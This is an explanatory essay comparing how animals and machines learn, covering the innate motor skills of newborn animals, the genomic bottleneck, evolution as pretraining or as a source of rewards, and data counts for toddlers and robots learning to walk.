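A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, Karpathy (2025) wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts*. If it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system would, it "wouldn't get very far at all". He concluded that its DNA must supply a powerful starting state for the brain, which evolution had trained, so animals don't prove that a machine could learn everything from experience. He considered much of what people call learning in animals closer to maturation. In an interview that month, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said the zebra's skill was "baked in", but that he had no idea how DNA could encode it.

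A rough calculation shows why random movement is too slow a way to learn to run. Suppose a zebra had only 20 muscles, each either on or off. That gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, at any one moment. Trying them all at ten a second would take about 29 hours, and running requires a long sequence of the right combinations. A sensible learner would skip most of them, but to do so it would need a prior, meaning existing information about which combinations are worth trying.

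So Karpathy is right that the zebra doesn't start from scratch at birth. It also can't have learned to run through months of watching, which is how LeCun thinks babies learn about the world. But even without random practice after birth, evolution isn't the only possible explanation, because the zebra's nervous system was active for months before it was born.

### Practice before birth

According to Lacquaniti and colleagues, human embryos begin to move five weeks after conception, with small, slow bends of the head or trunk. Whole-body movements follow at about seven weeks and continue throughout pregnancy, without an external trigger. Foetuses also kick with one leg, or with both together or in alternation. In chick embryos, muscle activity during the last week in the egg already resembles that of hatched chicks walking.

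Movement of this kind could serve as training. When a nerve cell fires and a leg twitches, the skin and joints send signals back a moment later. A developing nervous system could use these pairings to learn which cells move which parts of the body, which would be a form of self-supervised learning. Twitching continues during sleep after birth, and Sokoloff (2020) found that it is most frequent in babies' hands and feet and becomes more structured with age. This is consistent with twitches serving as training, but it doesn't show that they cause the development.

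Zebras spend 11 to 13 months in the womb. If a foetus moves for most of that time, it has had months of practice before it first stands up, which Karpathy's figure of a few dozen minutes doesn't include. But the womb is a poor place to learn to run, because the foetus is supported by fluid, with no ground to push against and no way to fall over. It might learn how its legs respond to commands, but it could hardly learn to balance on them.

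To test directly whether activity before birth is necessary, researchers can block it and see what the animal can do afterwards. In earlier attempts, the animals died at birth. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) describes a successful attempt with zebrafish. From 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day, while the brain was forming, the researchers kept the fish in an anaesthetic that blocks the electrical spikes nerve cells use to signal. They then showed moving stripes to the fish. Normal larvae turn and swim in the direction of the stripes, a response that keeps them in place in a stream.

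In their first hour out of the anaesthetic, the fish turned the right way 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They reached 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day, compared with 96% for normal fish.

The fish probably improved because the anaesthetic was leaving their bodies, not because they were learning. To test this, the researchers kept the fish in the dark between tests and recorded brain activity in three fish as the drug wore off. If the fish had been learning, their nerve cells should have responded to movement in general first and to a particular direction only later. Instead, the cells distinguished left from right as soon as they responded at all. In a separate experiment without the drug, fish raised in total darkness made 94% of their turns correctly on the first trial.

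The anaesthetised fish were not healthy. Some had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, and they never swam more than half as often as normal fish. Barabási and colleagues accept that the pattern generators for swimming may need activity to mature. These generators are the fish's counterpart to the zebra's stepping circuits. The drug also left some other forms of signalling between cells intact, so the experiment shows only that the fish could do without spikes, and Lehrman's point still applies.

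Even so, it is strong evidence that a nervous system can wire itself for a useful skill without any practice. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment with a hoofed animal, and following stripes is far simpler than galloping. In mammals, activity seems to matter more. *Complexity of modular neuromuscular control increases and variability decreases* describes basic stepping circuits that form well before birth and change a great deal afterwards, influenced by spontaneous activity and experience.

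Karpathy's conclusion still holds, with one qualification. Evolution probably supplied most of the zebra's ability to run, but some of it may have come from months of practice in the womb. That practice also depends on inheritance, because genes guide the growth of the circuits that produce the movements. It can teach the foetus about its own body but almost nothing about the savannah, so whatever prepares a newborn zebra for solid ground must have come from ancestors that ran on it.

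### The starting point of a human driver

A driving network with random parameters starts out like Karpathy's imaginary zebra, and no real animal starts that way. Some of the gap between such a network and a teenager therefore comes from what the teenager was born with. We can't tell from newborn animals whether a pretrained network starts out better or worse prepared than a baby.

The abilities of newborn animals also can't show how much humans inherit. We can't assume that a teenager has inherited everything a zebra has at birth, but a baby's helplessness doesn't show that people inherit little and learn the rest, because humans are born earlier in their development. An inherited ability may not appear until a child is one or ten, when it is very hard to tell how much came from inheritance and how much from experience.

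The rhythm of stepping is not much use for driving. The fish's skill is closer, because a larva that follows the stripes is steering by the way the scene moves, as drivers do. If people also inherit some of the wiring for this, a learner has part of the skill before the first lesson. But the evidence that such wiring can form without practice comes from a six-day-old fish, and a 17-year-old may have learned the skill from watching things move since infancy.

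## Whether evolution counts as training

If a teenager inherits part of the skill of driving, the 20 hours of practice don't include the evolution that produced that part. Some researchers therefore treat evolution as a very long training run that finished before the teenager was born, and think machines need so much data because they have to learn what people inherit.

Zador made the best-known case for taking inheritance this seriously, in 2019. Like LeCun, he asked how children learn from so few labelled examples. One system that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million of them. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect as many answers. LeCun's explanation is that children learn mostly from unlabelled experience. Zador doubted that this could be enough, because many animals have far less time to learn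 than children do. Spiders, for example, are ready to hunt when they hatch. He concluded that most animal behaviour comes from wiring laid down by genes rather than from clever learning of any kind.

One of his examples is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of different lengths and layouts, and a pup raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Lehrman's caution applies here too, because fostering rules out learning from the mother but not practice at digging. Still, practice alone seems unlikely to lead each species to its own design.

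Zador's argument leaves room for animals to learn important things. When rat pups first leave the nest, nerve cells in their brains begin to respond to particular places, forming a map. The pups inherit the ability to make the map, but what goes on it depends on where they live. A learner driver may similarly inherit a sense of space but have to learn the layout of a town. But his claim about "most behaviour" fits insects and other short-lived animals better than people, who, as he acknowledges, may spend more time learning than any other animal.

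### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. *Lost in translation* points out that this is about as much as a compact disc holds.

A complete list of the brain's connections would be far too long for the genome to hold. Zador assumes 10¹¹ nerve cells with about 1,000 connections (synapses) each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Identifying the target cell of each connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, even without the strength of each connection. This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per connection, the list would be about 17,000 times too long.

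Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells. A table of all their possible connections would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

A genome can still describe a large brain if it contains rules instead of a list of every connection. The rule "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres can also recognise molecules on the surfaces of other cells, so a rule can join cells carrying one marker to cells carrying another. The same instructions can build a circuit many times, as may happen in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. But rules this short cannot set 100 trillion connection strengths independently, so nobody can inherit a full set of finely adjusted connections.

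The genome probably holds much less useful information than it could. Peck and Waxman (2025) report in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that small changes tend to be harmful in at least 7% of the genome. Counting only that part gives 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. They warn against trusting the count, because the effect of one letter often depends on others. In their model genome of 5 million letters, every letter affects the value of all the rest, and evolution stops after about 17 useful mutations because any further change would do harm. Nearly all the letters are still random at that point, but counting this way would attribute 10 million bits to selection. Much of the real genome also has nothing to do with brains, since every cell needs instructions for getting energy and dividing.

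Although 49 megabytes is small compared with a brain, it could store an artificial network with about 24 million parameters at two bytes each, which is plenty for some useful skills.

### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov later tested whether a compact code could produce a network that works before it has learned anything (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). A small network represents the genome and a large one represents the brain. Each unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair sets the strength of every connection in the large network.

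The researchers wanted a small network G that would make this quantity as low as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the large network's error before its own training, H is the small network's complexity, and γ sets the size of the penalty for complexity. In practice, they fixed the small network's size and reduced E₀. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the process.

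| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Result before learning | Result after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| The same | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3.3 million | Up to about 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score | About twice the untrained score |
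| Making a simulated cheetah run | Not comparable | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | Often ran by tumbling or sliding |

A network with random weights gets about 10% of the digits or photographs right. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the digit network's accuracy to 10%, which shows that their arrangement mattered, not just their overall spread. The BeamRider result is less impressive than its compression suggests, because ordinary training only doubled an untrained network's score.

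"Before learning" here means before the final network does any learning, but its ancestors had already done a great deal. The digit experiment used 500 cycles of 10,000 images each, or about 83 passes through the training set, while ordinary training took about 20 passes. The method moved the use of data to earlier generations and increased it. The final network is extremely sample-efficient by the marginal measure, but by the total measure it is less efficient than a network that starts from scratch.

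The researchers also tested whether the inherited code helped with new tasks. A code learned from handwritten digits made the network slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes, as if it had to forget the digits first. A code learned from photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but meant passing on 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers passed on only the layers nearest the image, the compressed version beat the full copy. Passing on only the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers had picked up features common to many images, while the last ones were specific to the original categories.

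The cheetah experiment gives the best evidence that a bottleneck can improve what a learner inherits. Without compression, the simulated animal often found odd ways to move forward, such as gliding on its back. The compressed networks produced only normal running. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts and the uncompressed ones took much longer. This is probably because a small code has no room for tricks that depend on exact conditions.

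On the photograph task, however, the compressed networks started out performing better than random ones but learned no faster. An inheritance like this would explain why a teenager is good at something on the first day, but not why the teenager improves quickly after that.

These experiments show that compact codes for useful networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them. After each cycle, Shuvaev and colleagues adjusted the "genome" to match what the large network had learned. They acknowledge that this is a form of Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on what they learned, and that it is biologically unrealistic. A parent who learns to drive doesn't pass that skill on genetically. The compression is also far less than a human brain would need. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Koulakov puts the compression needed for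 the cortex at 400,000-fold, over 100 times the BeamRider figure.

Other groups have built on the idea. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues copied one small circuit many times and used a generating network only for the links between copies. The resulting network had to track whether the last few digits in a stream of zeros and ones added up to an odd or even number. As the number of digits to remember increased, the generating network hardly had to grow, while direct training needed more parameters for every added copy. With smaller circuits, the generated links also held up better when the researchers added random noise to them. This fits the suggestion that cortex repeats a basic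 circuit, but the task is very different from anything an animal does.

### Evolution as pretraining

The most literal way to count evolution as training is to treat it as pretraining, so that a baby's brain is like a network whose parameters already hold a lot of knowledge. The skills of newborn animals make this view appealing. If this view is right, LeCun's comparison is clearly unfair to any machine that starts from random parameters.

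Patel objects that the genome is too small. He points out that leading AI models take up terabytes, while the genome is 3 gigabytes and only 1% to 2% of it codes for proteins. His 3-gigabyte figure counts a whole byte for each base pair. The correct figure is 0.75 gigabytes, which makes his point stronger.

He is right that evolution can't have handed down anything like a fully trained brain. But he assumes that inherited parameters have to be stored one by one, and the bottleneck experiments show that they don't. A short code can generate a large network that already performs well at one narrow task, and several such codes would fit easily in 49 megabytes. So evolution could have pretrained some parts of the brain and left most of it to experience. Sutskever took a similar position in *Ilya Sutskever*, his 2025 conversation with Patel. He said evolution had given people "a small amount of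 the most useful information possible", and thought the case was strong for vision, hearing and movement.

Zador also points out that engineers who reuse a pretrained network usually copy all or most of its connections, including those that suit only the old task, whereas an animal's inherited wiring has to be compressed into its genome. This compression should favour wiring that is useful in many situations. The house-number and cheetah results support this, but the clothing result shows that compression doesn't guarantee it.

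### Evolution as the engineer

Patel thinks evolution's contribution was closer to finding good hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as how many layers a network has. Zador describes an inner loop, in which an animal learns during its life, and an outer loop, in which selection changes the brain that does the learning. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies this structure to artificial networks by evolving a compact set of rules for how connections change with experience, instead of evolving the connections themselves.

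Steven Byrnes, whose version of the teenage-driver argument gives the machine the equivalent of a childhood to learn in, takes this further in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the full range of tasks.) He compares the genome to the source code for a program that learns to play Pac-Man. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training the program, and an adult corresponds to the trained player. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code, so it isn't part of the training.

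Byrnes also argues that engineers needn't repeat evolution's search. Automated search is useful for finding programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a long time to run, so testing millions of them requires a lot of computation, but they rest on a few general principles that people can work out. The Wright brothers similarly borrowed ideas from soaring birds without using an evolutionary search to design their gliders.

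If he is right, evolution should be compared with the decades of research behind a driving system's design, not with the miles driven by Waymo's cars. Some researchers copied biology directly. Zador gives the example of convolutional networks, which were partly inspired by the structure of the visual system. They apply the same small filter across a whole image, so they don't have to learn separately what a pedestrian looks like in each corner of the view. A driving system that uses such a network has a prior too, even when its parameters start out random.

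Animals inherit particular skills as well as ways of learning, which makes it difficult to compare the genome to source code for a learner. A general learning rule wouldn't specify the shape of a deer mouse's tunnel or make a zebrafish larva turn in the right direction. Byrnes allows for this by dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies rewards and instincts. But once source code includes ready-made behaviour, it is no longer clearly distinct from pretrained parameters. His essay was also about how people will build AGI, so it doesn't show how much of a driver's ability is innate.

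### Evolution as a source of rewards

Evolution may also have shaped what the brain tries to learn. Engineers choose this for an artificial network by setting a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, or a reward, the score in reinforcement learning. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone* that engineers tend to prefer mathematically simple loss functions. He suspects that evolution built many complicated ones, for different parts of the brain and different stages of childhood.

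This would get around the size problem, because a rule that rewards something can be very short. Patel suggested that a thousand lines of code could hold a thousand such rules. The learner would gain the knowledge itself from experience, guided by the rewards toward what is worth knowing.

In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone explains why survival wouldn't work as the reward. An animal killed by its mistake can't learn from it. Evolution therefore added rewards that come earlier, for things such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Young songbirds show how such a reward might work. They memorise an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times, and dopamine-releasing cells respond according to how closely each note matches the memory. The bird seems to inherit the urge to copy but has to learn the song.

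LeCun's car on the cliff road gets its bad score only when it falls. A value function gives a learner earlier feedback by estimating, partway through an attempt, how well things are likely to turn out. A chess player who loses a piece knows well before checkmate that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks teenagers use a value function to correct their driving without a teacher scoring every move. He said they sense from the start how badly they are driving and how unsure they are. He suspects that emotions set by evolution shape this sense, and recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks.

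One remembered case is weak evidence, but the idea applies well to learning to drive. Fear near an edge or of a fast-approaching lorry would warn a learner before any crash. Some of this fear may be innate, since mice defend themselves against a shape that grows quickly overhead. But the warning isn't always effective. The Virginia teenagers often sped, so either their sense of how the drive was going included no warning to slow down, or they felt one and didn't act on it.

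The most serious difficulty, which Sutskever raised himself, is that it is hard to imagine how genes could reward good standing among other people, since the brain can recognise it only after a lot of learning. Genes that connect the smell of food to a reward are much easier to imagine, because smell has a sensor. He considered whether evolution might reward activity at a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who have half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

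Driving raises the same difficulty, because genes can't specify a lane or a red light. Byrnes has proposed an answer, which Marblestone finds convincing. Suppose an innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles toward them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance, using anything the person knows. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to trigger the flinch, although the genes specified only the flinch. In the same way, brake lights could come to trigger an innate alarm at things that rush toward the face.

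Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, but he cites in its favour a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places the innate rewards. We would expect this if most of the detailed instructions that evolved were there. But those regions also control functions such as heart rate, which could require special cells for other reasons.

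A good value function would help a system learn from less data. Sutskever thinks a system could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. Engineers can also write their own rewards for driving, as Wayve did. If inherited rewards explain much of how quickly a teenager learns to drive, the human advantage comes partly from what people are rewarded for learning, and their learning algorithm could be quite ordinary.

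### Why generations don't convert into hours

Adding evolution's experience to the teenager's is a flawed way to settle the matter, because the answer depends on what we count. Zador writes of quadrillions of individuals living over hundreds of millions of years. If each of a quadrillion ancestors and their relatives had lived for just one hour, that would be 10¹⁵ hours of experience, about a billion times the millions of hours in LeCun's estimate for trial and error. Machines would then look extremely efficient. But if we count only the information passed on through genes, the whole human genome holds about as much data as an hour of streaming video, and adding it to a childhood makes almost no difference.

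The hours don't count because selection discards nearly everything that happens in them. An ancestor might have spent 40 years learning how animals move and where the ground gives way, but the genome kept none of it. Selection responds only to how many offspring each individual leaves. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit on what a population can gain from this in one generation:

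ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

ΔD is the information gained, in bits, and N is the size of the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 when selection acts on both parents. ⟨C⟩ measures how unequal individuals' chances of leaving offspring are. It is zero when all chances are equal, and the population then gains no information. Dividing by N gives a limit of k⟨C⟩ bits per life. For sexual reproduction with a variance of 0.1 in relative fitness, a value picked for illustration, the limit is less than a third of a bit.

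Actual gains can be much smaller. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes J. B. S. Haldane's finding that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant through a population doesn't depend on how strong selection is. Motoo Kimura later showed that the number of deaths per member of the population equals the information gained, apart from a difference in units. Suppose a variant starts in one individual in 1,000 and ends up in all of them. The gain is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In the simplest case, this takes ln 1,000 ≈ 7 deaths for every member of the population, spread over many generations. A population of 10,000 would need about 70,000 deaths to gain as much information as one label that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories.

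Even this overstates what evolution could contribute to driving, because none of those bits are about roads, whereas an hour of recorded driving is entirely about driving. Cars have existed for only about five human generations, so skill at driving could not have affected how many children earlier ancestors had. Selection may have improved abilities that drivers now use, such as judging how fast something is approaching, but for other reasons.

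A more workable measure of a prior is how much training it saves on a particular task. Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph code saved about 19 out of 20 training passes for reading house numbers, while their digit code increased the training needed to recognise clothes. We can't get the same figure for evolution and driving, because there are no teenagers without the evolved inheritance to compare with ordinary ones.

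## How infants and robots learn to walk

Walking allows a more direct comparison of people and machines than driving does. Both learn to walk, and children start at about one, without the sixteen years a new driver has had to pick up other skills. Toddlers practise a great deal, but at least one robot has learned to walk with less practice than a toddler gets in a morning.

### How much toddlers walk

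Psychologists traditionally studied infant walking by coaxing babies along a straight path, but as one researcher explained in Popular Science, babies veer off or stop halfway to pick lint off the carpet. So Karen Adolph and her colleagues at New York University filmed infants at play and counted their steps and falls. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), they reported an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour.

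*Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012) describes a study of 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months. Most played in a laboratory playroom with a caregiver, and the researchers filmed another 15 at home, according to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*. The recordings lasted between 15 minutes and an hour (Asian News International's *Babies learn to walk after dozens of falls per day*). The infants moved only 32.3% of the time but covered 701 metres an hour.

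To estimate a day's practice, the researchers assumed six hours of this kind of activity, about half of a toddler's waking day. If we also assume that the rate stays the same for 90 days, the first three months of walking come to well over a million steps:

| | Per hour of play | Per day | First 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,368 | 14,208 | 1.28 million |
| Falls | 17 | 102 | 9,180 |
| Distance | 701 metres | 4.2 km | 379 km |
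| Time spent moving | 19 minutes | 1.9 hours | 174 hours |

The step count is probably too high for the first few weeks, because infants take more steps as they improve. Jarrett says it also includes crawling steps. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day, or 810,000 in 90 days. A million is a reasonable round number.

Toddlers get that much practice, but they may need far less. Nobody has restricted toddlers' walking to find the minimum, and their brains are also maturing while they practice. The count also leaves out earlier practice, since babies can already take a few steps on the first of the 90 days, after a year of kicking, crawling and standing up. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* notes that researchers don't know how much leg movement a baby needs before it can walk.

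### Short walks to nowhere in particular

*Learning to Move in a Changing Body in a Changing World* (Cole and Adolph, 2023) reports that 73% of infants' walks follow a curved path. The average walk is about eight steps long, and between a third and a half are three steps or fewer. Half of walks mix forward steps with sideways and backward ones, and a quarter contain no forward steps. These proportions hardly change between the first week of walking and nine months later, so the wandering isn't a sign of poor balance.

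Infants usually don't walk to get somewhere, and they walk as much in an empty room as in one full of toys. Once a walk has passed three steps, it has about a 10% chance of ending at each step, whether the infant has taken four steps or 40. The chance that it continues for another n steps is therefore 0.9ⁿ, which is about 4% for 30 more steps.

Cole and Adolph argue that this irregularity is good training. On a curve, the two sides of the body have to move differently, and every start or stop means losing or regaining balance. Inherited circuits can produce steady stepping, but that is not enough to get around a living room.

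An infant's body and clothing also change, so a toddler who memorised one exact way to walk would soon have to learn another. Infants grow in bursts of 0.5 to 2 centimetres in a single day, separated by two to 63 days without growth. Compared with walking naked, wearing a thin disposable nappy sets a toddler's gait back by the equivalent of five weeks' experience, and a bulky cloth one by eight.

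Infants fall often as they learn to walk, but the falls do little harm. Infants are light, slow and close to the floor, and Cole and Adolph calculate that their falls involve 18 times less energy than if they were adult-sized and walked at adult speed. They rarely fuss afterwards. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* used videos of infants at home and found that they fall less as they gain experience. But experienced walkers still fall, partly because they move on to climbing, spinning and jumping.

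A toddler learning to walk can make 9,000 mistakes in three months and carry on playing. Learner drivers can't practise this way, because one bad mistake in a car may be fatal. So if people learn to drive with few crashes, they must be relying on something other than the method they used as toddlers.

### Robots that trained on toddlers' paths

Researchers can assign simulated robots to different kinds of practice, which they can't do with babies. In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) trained teams of robots to walk in different ways and then had them play football. Each robot was a humanoid 57 centimetres tall with 22 joints. It could already walk slowly, using a hand-built program with more than 40 settings, such as step length and torso height. Training adjusted 25 of these settings over 300 rounds, rewarding the robot for the distance it covered towards a target and penalising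 it for falling or overshooting.

One team trained on the paths of real infants. The researchers took four minutes of walking from each of 15 infants and joined these paths into an hour-long course, which the robot followed step by step, stopping where the infants had stopped. Three other teams each trained on squares, circles or straight lines, and a fifth had no training. Every pair of teams then played 1,000 matches, so each team played 4,000.

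| Training | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| None | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

Football requires sharp turns, which the straight-line robots had never practised, so part of the infant team's advantage came from having trained on movements the test required. The infant course also lasted an hour, while the straight-line course consisted of ten nine-second stretches, or a minute and a half. The infant team may therefore have benefited from the amount of walking as well as its variety.

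A second tournament dealt with the problem of length by making every course an hour long. The researchers sorted the other 75 infants into five groups by how much their walking varied in shape, direction, number of steps, and number of starts and stops, and each group supplied one course. The team trained on the group that varied a lot in every respect won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54. Playing 1,000 matches removes most of the luck from the football, but each team had only one final set of walking settings, so a team could still have been lucky in training. The experiments are good evidence that varied practice beats walking in straight lines, but weaker evidence about which toddlers' habits are best.

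All the trained teams used the same learning method, so the differences between them came from what they practised. This matters when comparing people with machines, because a learner can gain more from each hour by choosing better practice, without a better algorithm. Engineers can also choose better practice for a machine. The robots that won the 2017 world championship in this kind of football trained on a varied course that their designers picked by hand.

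In a follow-up, *Walking and falling*, Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps infants learn to walk that their falls have such minor consequences. They ran 12,500 training simulations with penalties for falling that ranged from zero to 100 times the usual value. The robots walked farthest and best with no penalty, and the benefit was greater on paths they had not trained on. They could still have learned from falling, because a robot on the floor isn't getting any closer to its target and so probably lost some reward. But a heavy extra penalty can make a learner too timid to try as many things.

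### Thousands of simulated robots at once

The football robots started with a program that could already walk. Other robots learn with a neural network that begins with random parameters, and most of them do it in simulation. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal as follows:

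1. Engineers simulate 4,096 copies of the robot on a single graphics processor. All the copies share one network.
2. Fifty times a second, the network receives each copy's speed, tilt and joint positions, along with 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. It then chooses a target angle for every joint.
3. A formula with nine terms scores the result. It rewards moving at the requested speed and in the requested direction, and subtracts points for things such as jerky movement and collisions.
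4. After each copy has made 24 decisions, which takes about half a second of simulated time, the training program uses all 98,304 decisions to adjust the network.
5. Copies that fall start again. Those that cross their patch of ground move to a harder one, with steps that rise from 5 to 20 centimetres.
6. After 1,500 adjustments, engineers load the network onto the real robot, where it stops learning.

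The whole process took under 20 minutes of *wall-clock time* (time on an ordinary clock), or under four minutes for flat ground. Together, the robots made about 147 million decisions (98,304 × 1,500), which at 50 a second is 819 hours, or 34 days, of combined practice. No single copy practised for more than 12 minutes, but the network learned from all of them.

A network trained this way can fail on a real robot because the simulation never matches reality exactly. To prepare it, Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added errors to the sensor readings and shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds. They also used a second neural network to imitate the robot's motors, which are hard to describe with equations. In simulation, the robot climbed 20-centimetre stairs nearly every time. The real robot could also climb stairs, but the map it built with its laser scanner was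 imperfect, so the researchers had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

### Twenty minutes on a real robot

A robot can learn to walk without simulation. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) used a laptop to train a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, as it moved. The robot moved at random for the first minute. After that, the laptop updated the robot's neural networks between actions, 20 times a second.

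The method depends on getting more out of each moment of experience. One network chooses the actions, and a second, called the critic, acts as a value function, predicting the reward still to come. If the robot takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and ends up in situation s′, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action and γ, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The robot also stores its experiences and goes back over them, and Smith and colleagues updated the critic 20 times for every action. More updates had tended to make a critic's estimates too optimistic, but a standard way of keeping the numbers inside the network within bounds largely solved this.

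On flat ground the robot mostly shuffled backwards at first. After five minutes it could inch forwards, and after ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance. By 20 minutes it could walk. All four attempts on this surface succeeded with fewer than 20,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of movement. The researchers also trained it from scratch on a mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a deep layer of bark, each in about 20 minutes.

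In a 2022 project called DayDreamer, Philipp Wu and colleagues had taught the same model of robot to walk in an hour. Their robot learned a world model from its own movements and used it to generate extra practice, much as LeCun recommends. According to Smith and colleagues, it needed about 72,000 real-world decisions, over three times as many as their own robot. But DayDreamer had no separate routine for getting the robot back on its feet, so the difference doesn't show which method is better.

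### Humanoids

Two-legged robots are harder to train because they have more joints to coordinate and fall more easily. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They combined the two approaches by running thousands of simulated robots at once and, like Smith and colleagues, storing and reusing the experience. The simulated robots walked on rough ground while the researchers changed their weight, delayed their actions and pushed them, every one to three seconds in the hardest version. The trained networks then controlled the real robots.

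With four larger processors and 16,384 simulated copies, the same methods taught the G1 to imitate recorded human movements. The real robot could perform a dance lasting more than two minutes.

Work in 2026 has moved on to harder tasks and the remaining mismatch between simulation and reality. In *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026), one trained network handled several loads on a real robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the turning forces at the joints to prepare humanoids for the real world. *SHOES* (2026) is about adapting skills from simulation to a legged robot's actual hardware.

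### Which learner is faster?

The answer changes with the measure:

| Learner | Wall-clock time | Total practice | Practice in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler, first 90 days of walking | Three months | 174 hours of movement | 174 hours, about a million steps |
| ANYmal, four legs, 2021 | Under 20 minutes | 819 simulated hours | None |
| A1, four legs, 2022 | About 20 minutes | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
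| G1 and T1, two legs, 2025 | 15 minutes | Thousands of simulated robots practising at once | None |

By the clock, the robots win easily. By total practice, the toddler needed only about a fifth as much as ANYmal, but around 600 times as much as the A1. ANYmal and the humanoids come first if only real-world practice counts, because they had none before they could walk. (Smith and colleagues put ANYmal's simulated practice at 80 hours, but the settings that Rudin and colleagues list give ten times that.)

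A robot's decision is also much smaller than a toddler's step. A toddler making fifty decisions a second for 174 hours would make about 31 million, so comparing ANYmal's 147 million decisions with a toddler's million steps would exaggerate the difference about thirtyfold.

The learners also reached different standards. The A1 learned to walk forwards, on four legs, on the surface where it had trained. A toddler walks on two legs, turns and stops, and carries something on about a third of its walks. But in their first weeks of walking, toddlers step straight over drops and an experimenter has to catch them, even if they had learned to avoid such drops as crawlers.

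Comparing the two four-legged robots is more useful for judging LeCun's argument than comparing either of them with a child. Both robots learned by reinforcement learning, yet ANYmal used about 7,000 times as many decisions as the A1. Some of those decisions were spent on stairs and rough ground, but even if flat ground took only a fifth of the total, the ratio would still be about 1,500 to one. The researchers who used ANYmal were trying to save wall-clock time, and simulated experience was easy to generate, so they had little reason to limit how much they used. The amount of data a machine used can therefore be a very poor guide to how much it needed, and the same may be true of the billions of simulated miles used to develop a driverless taxi.

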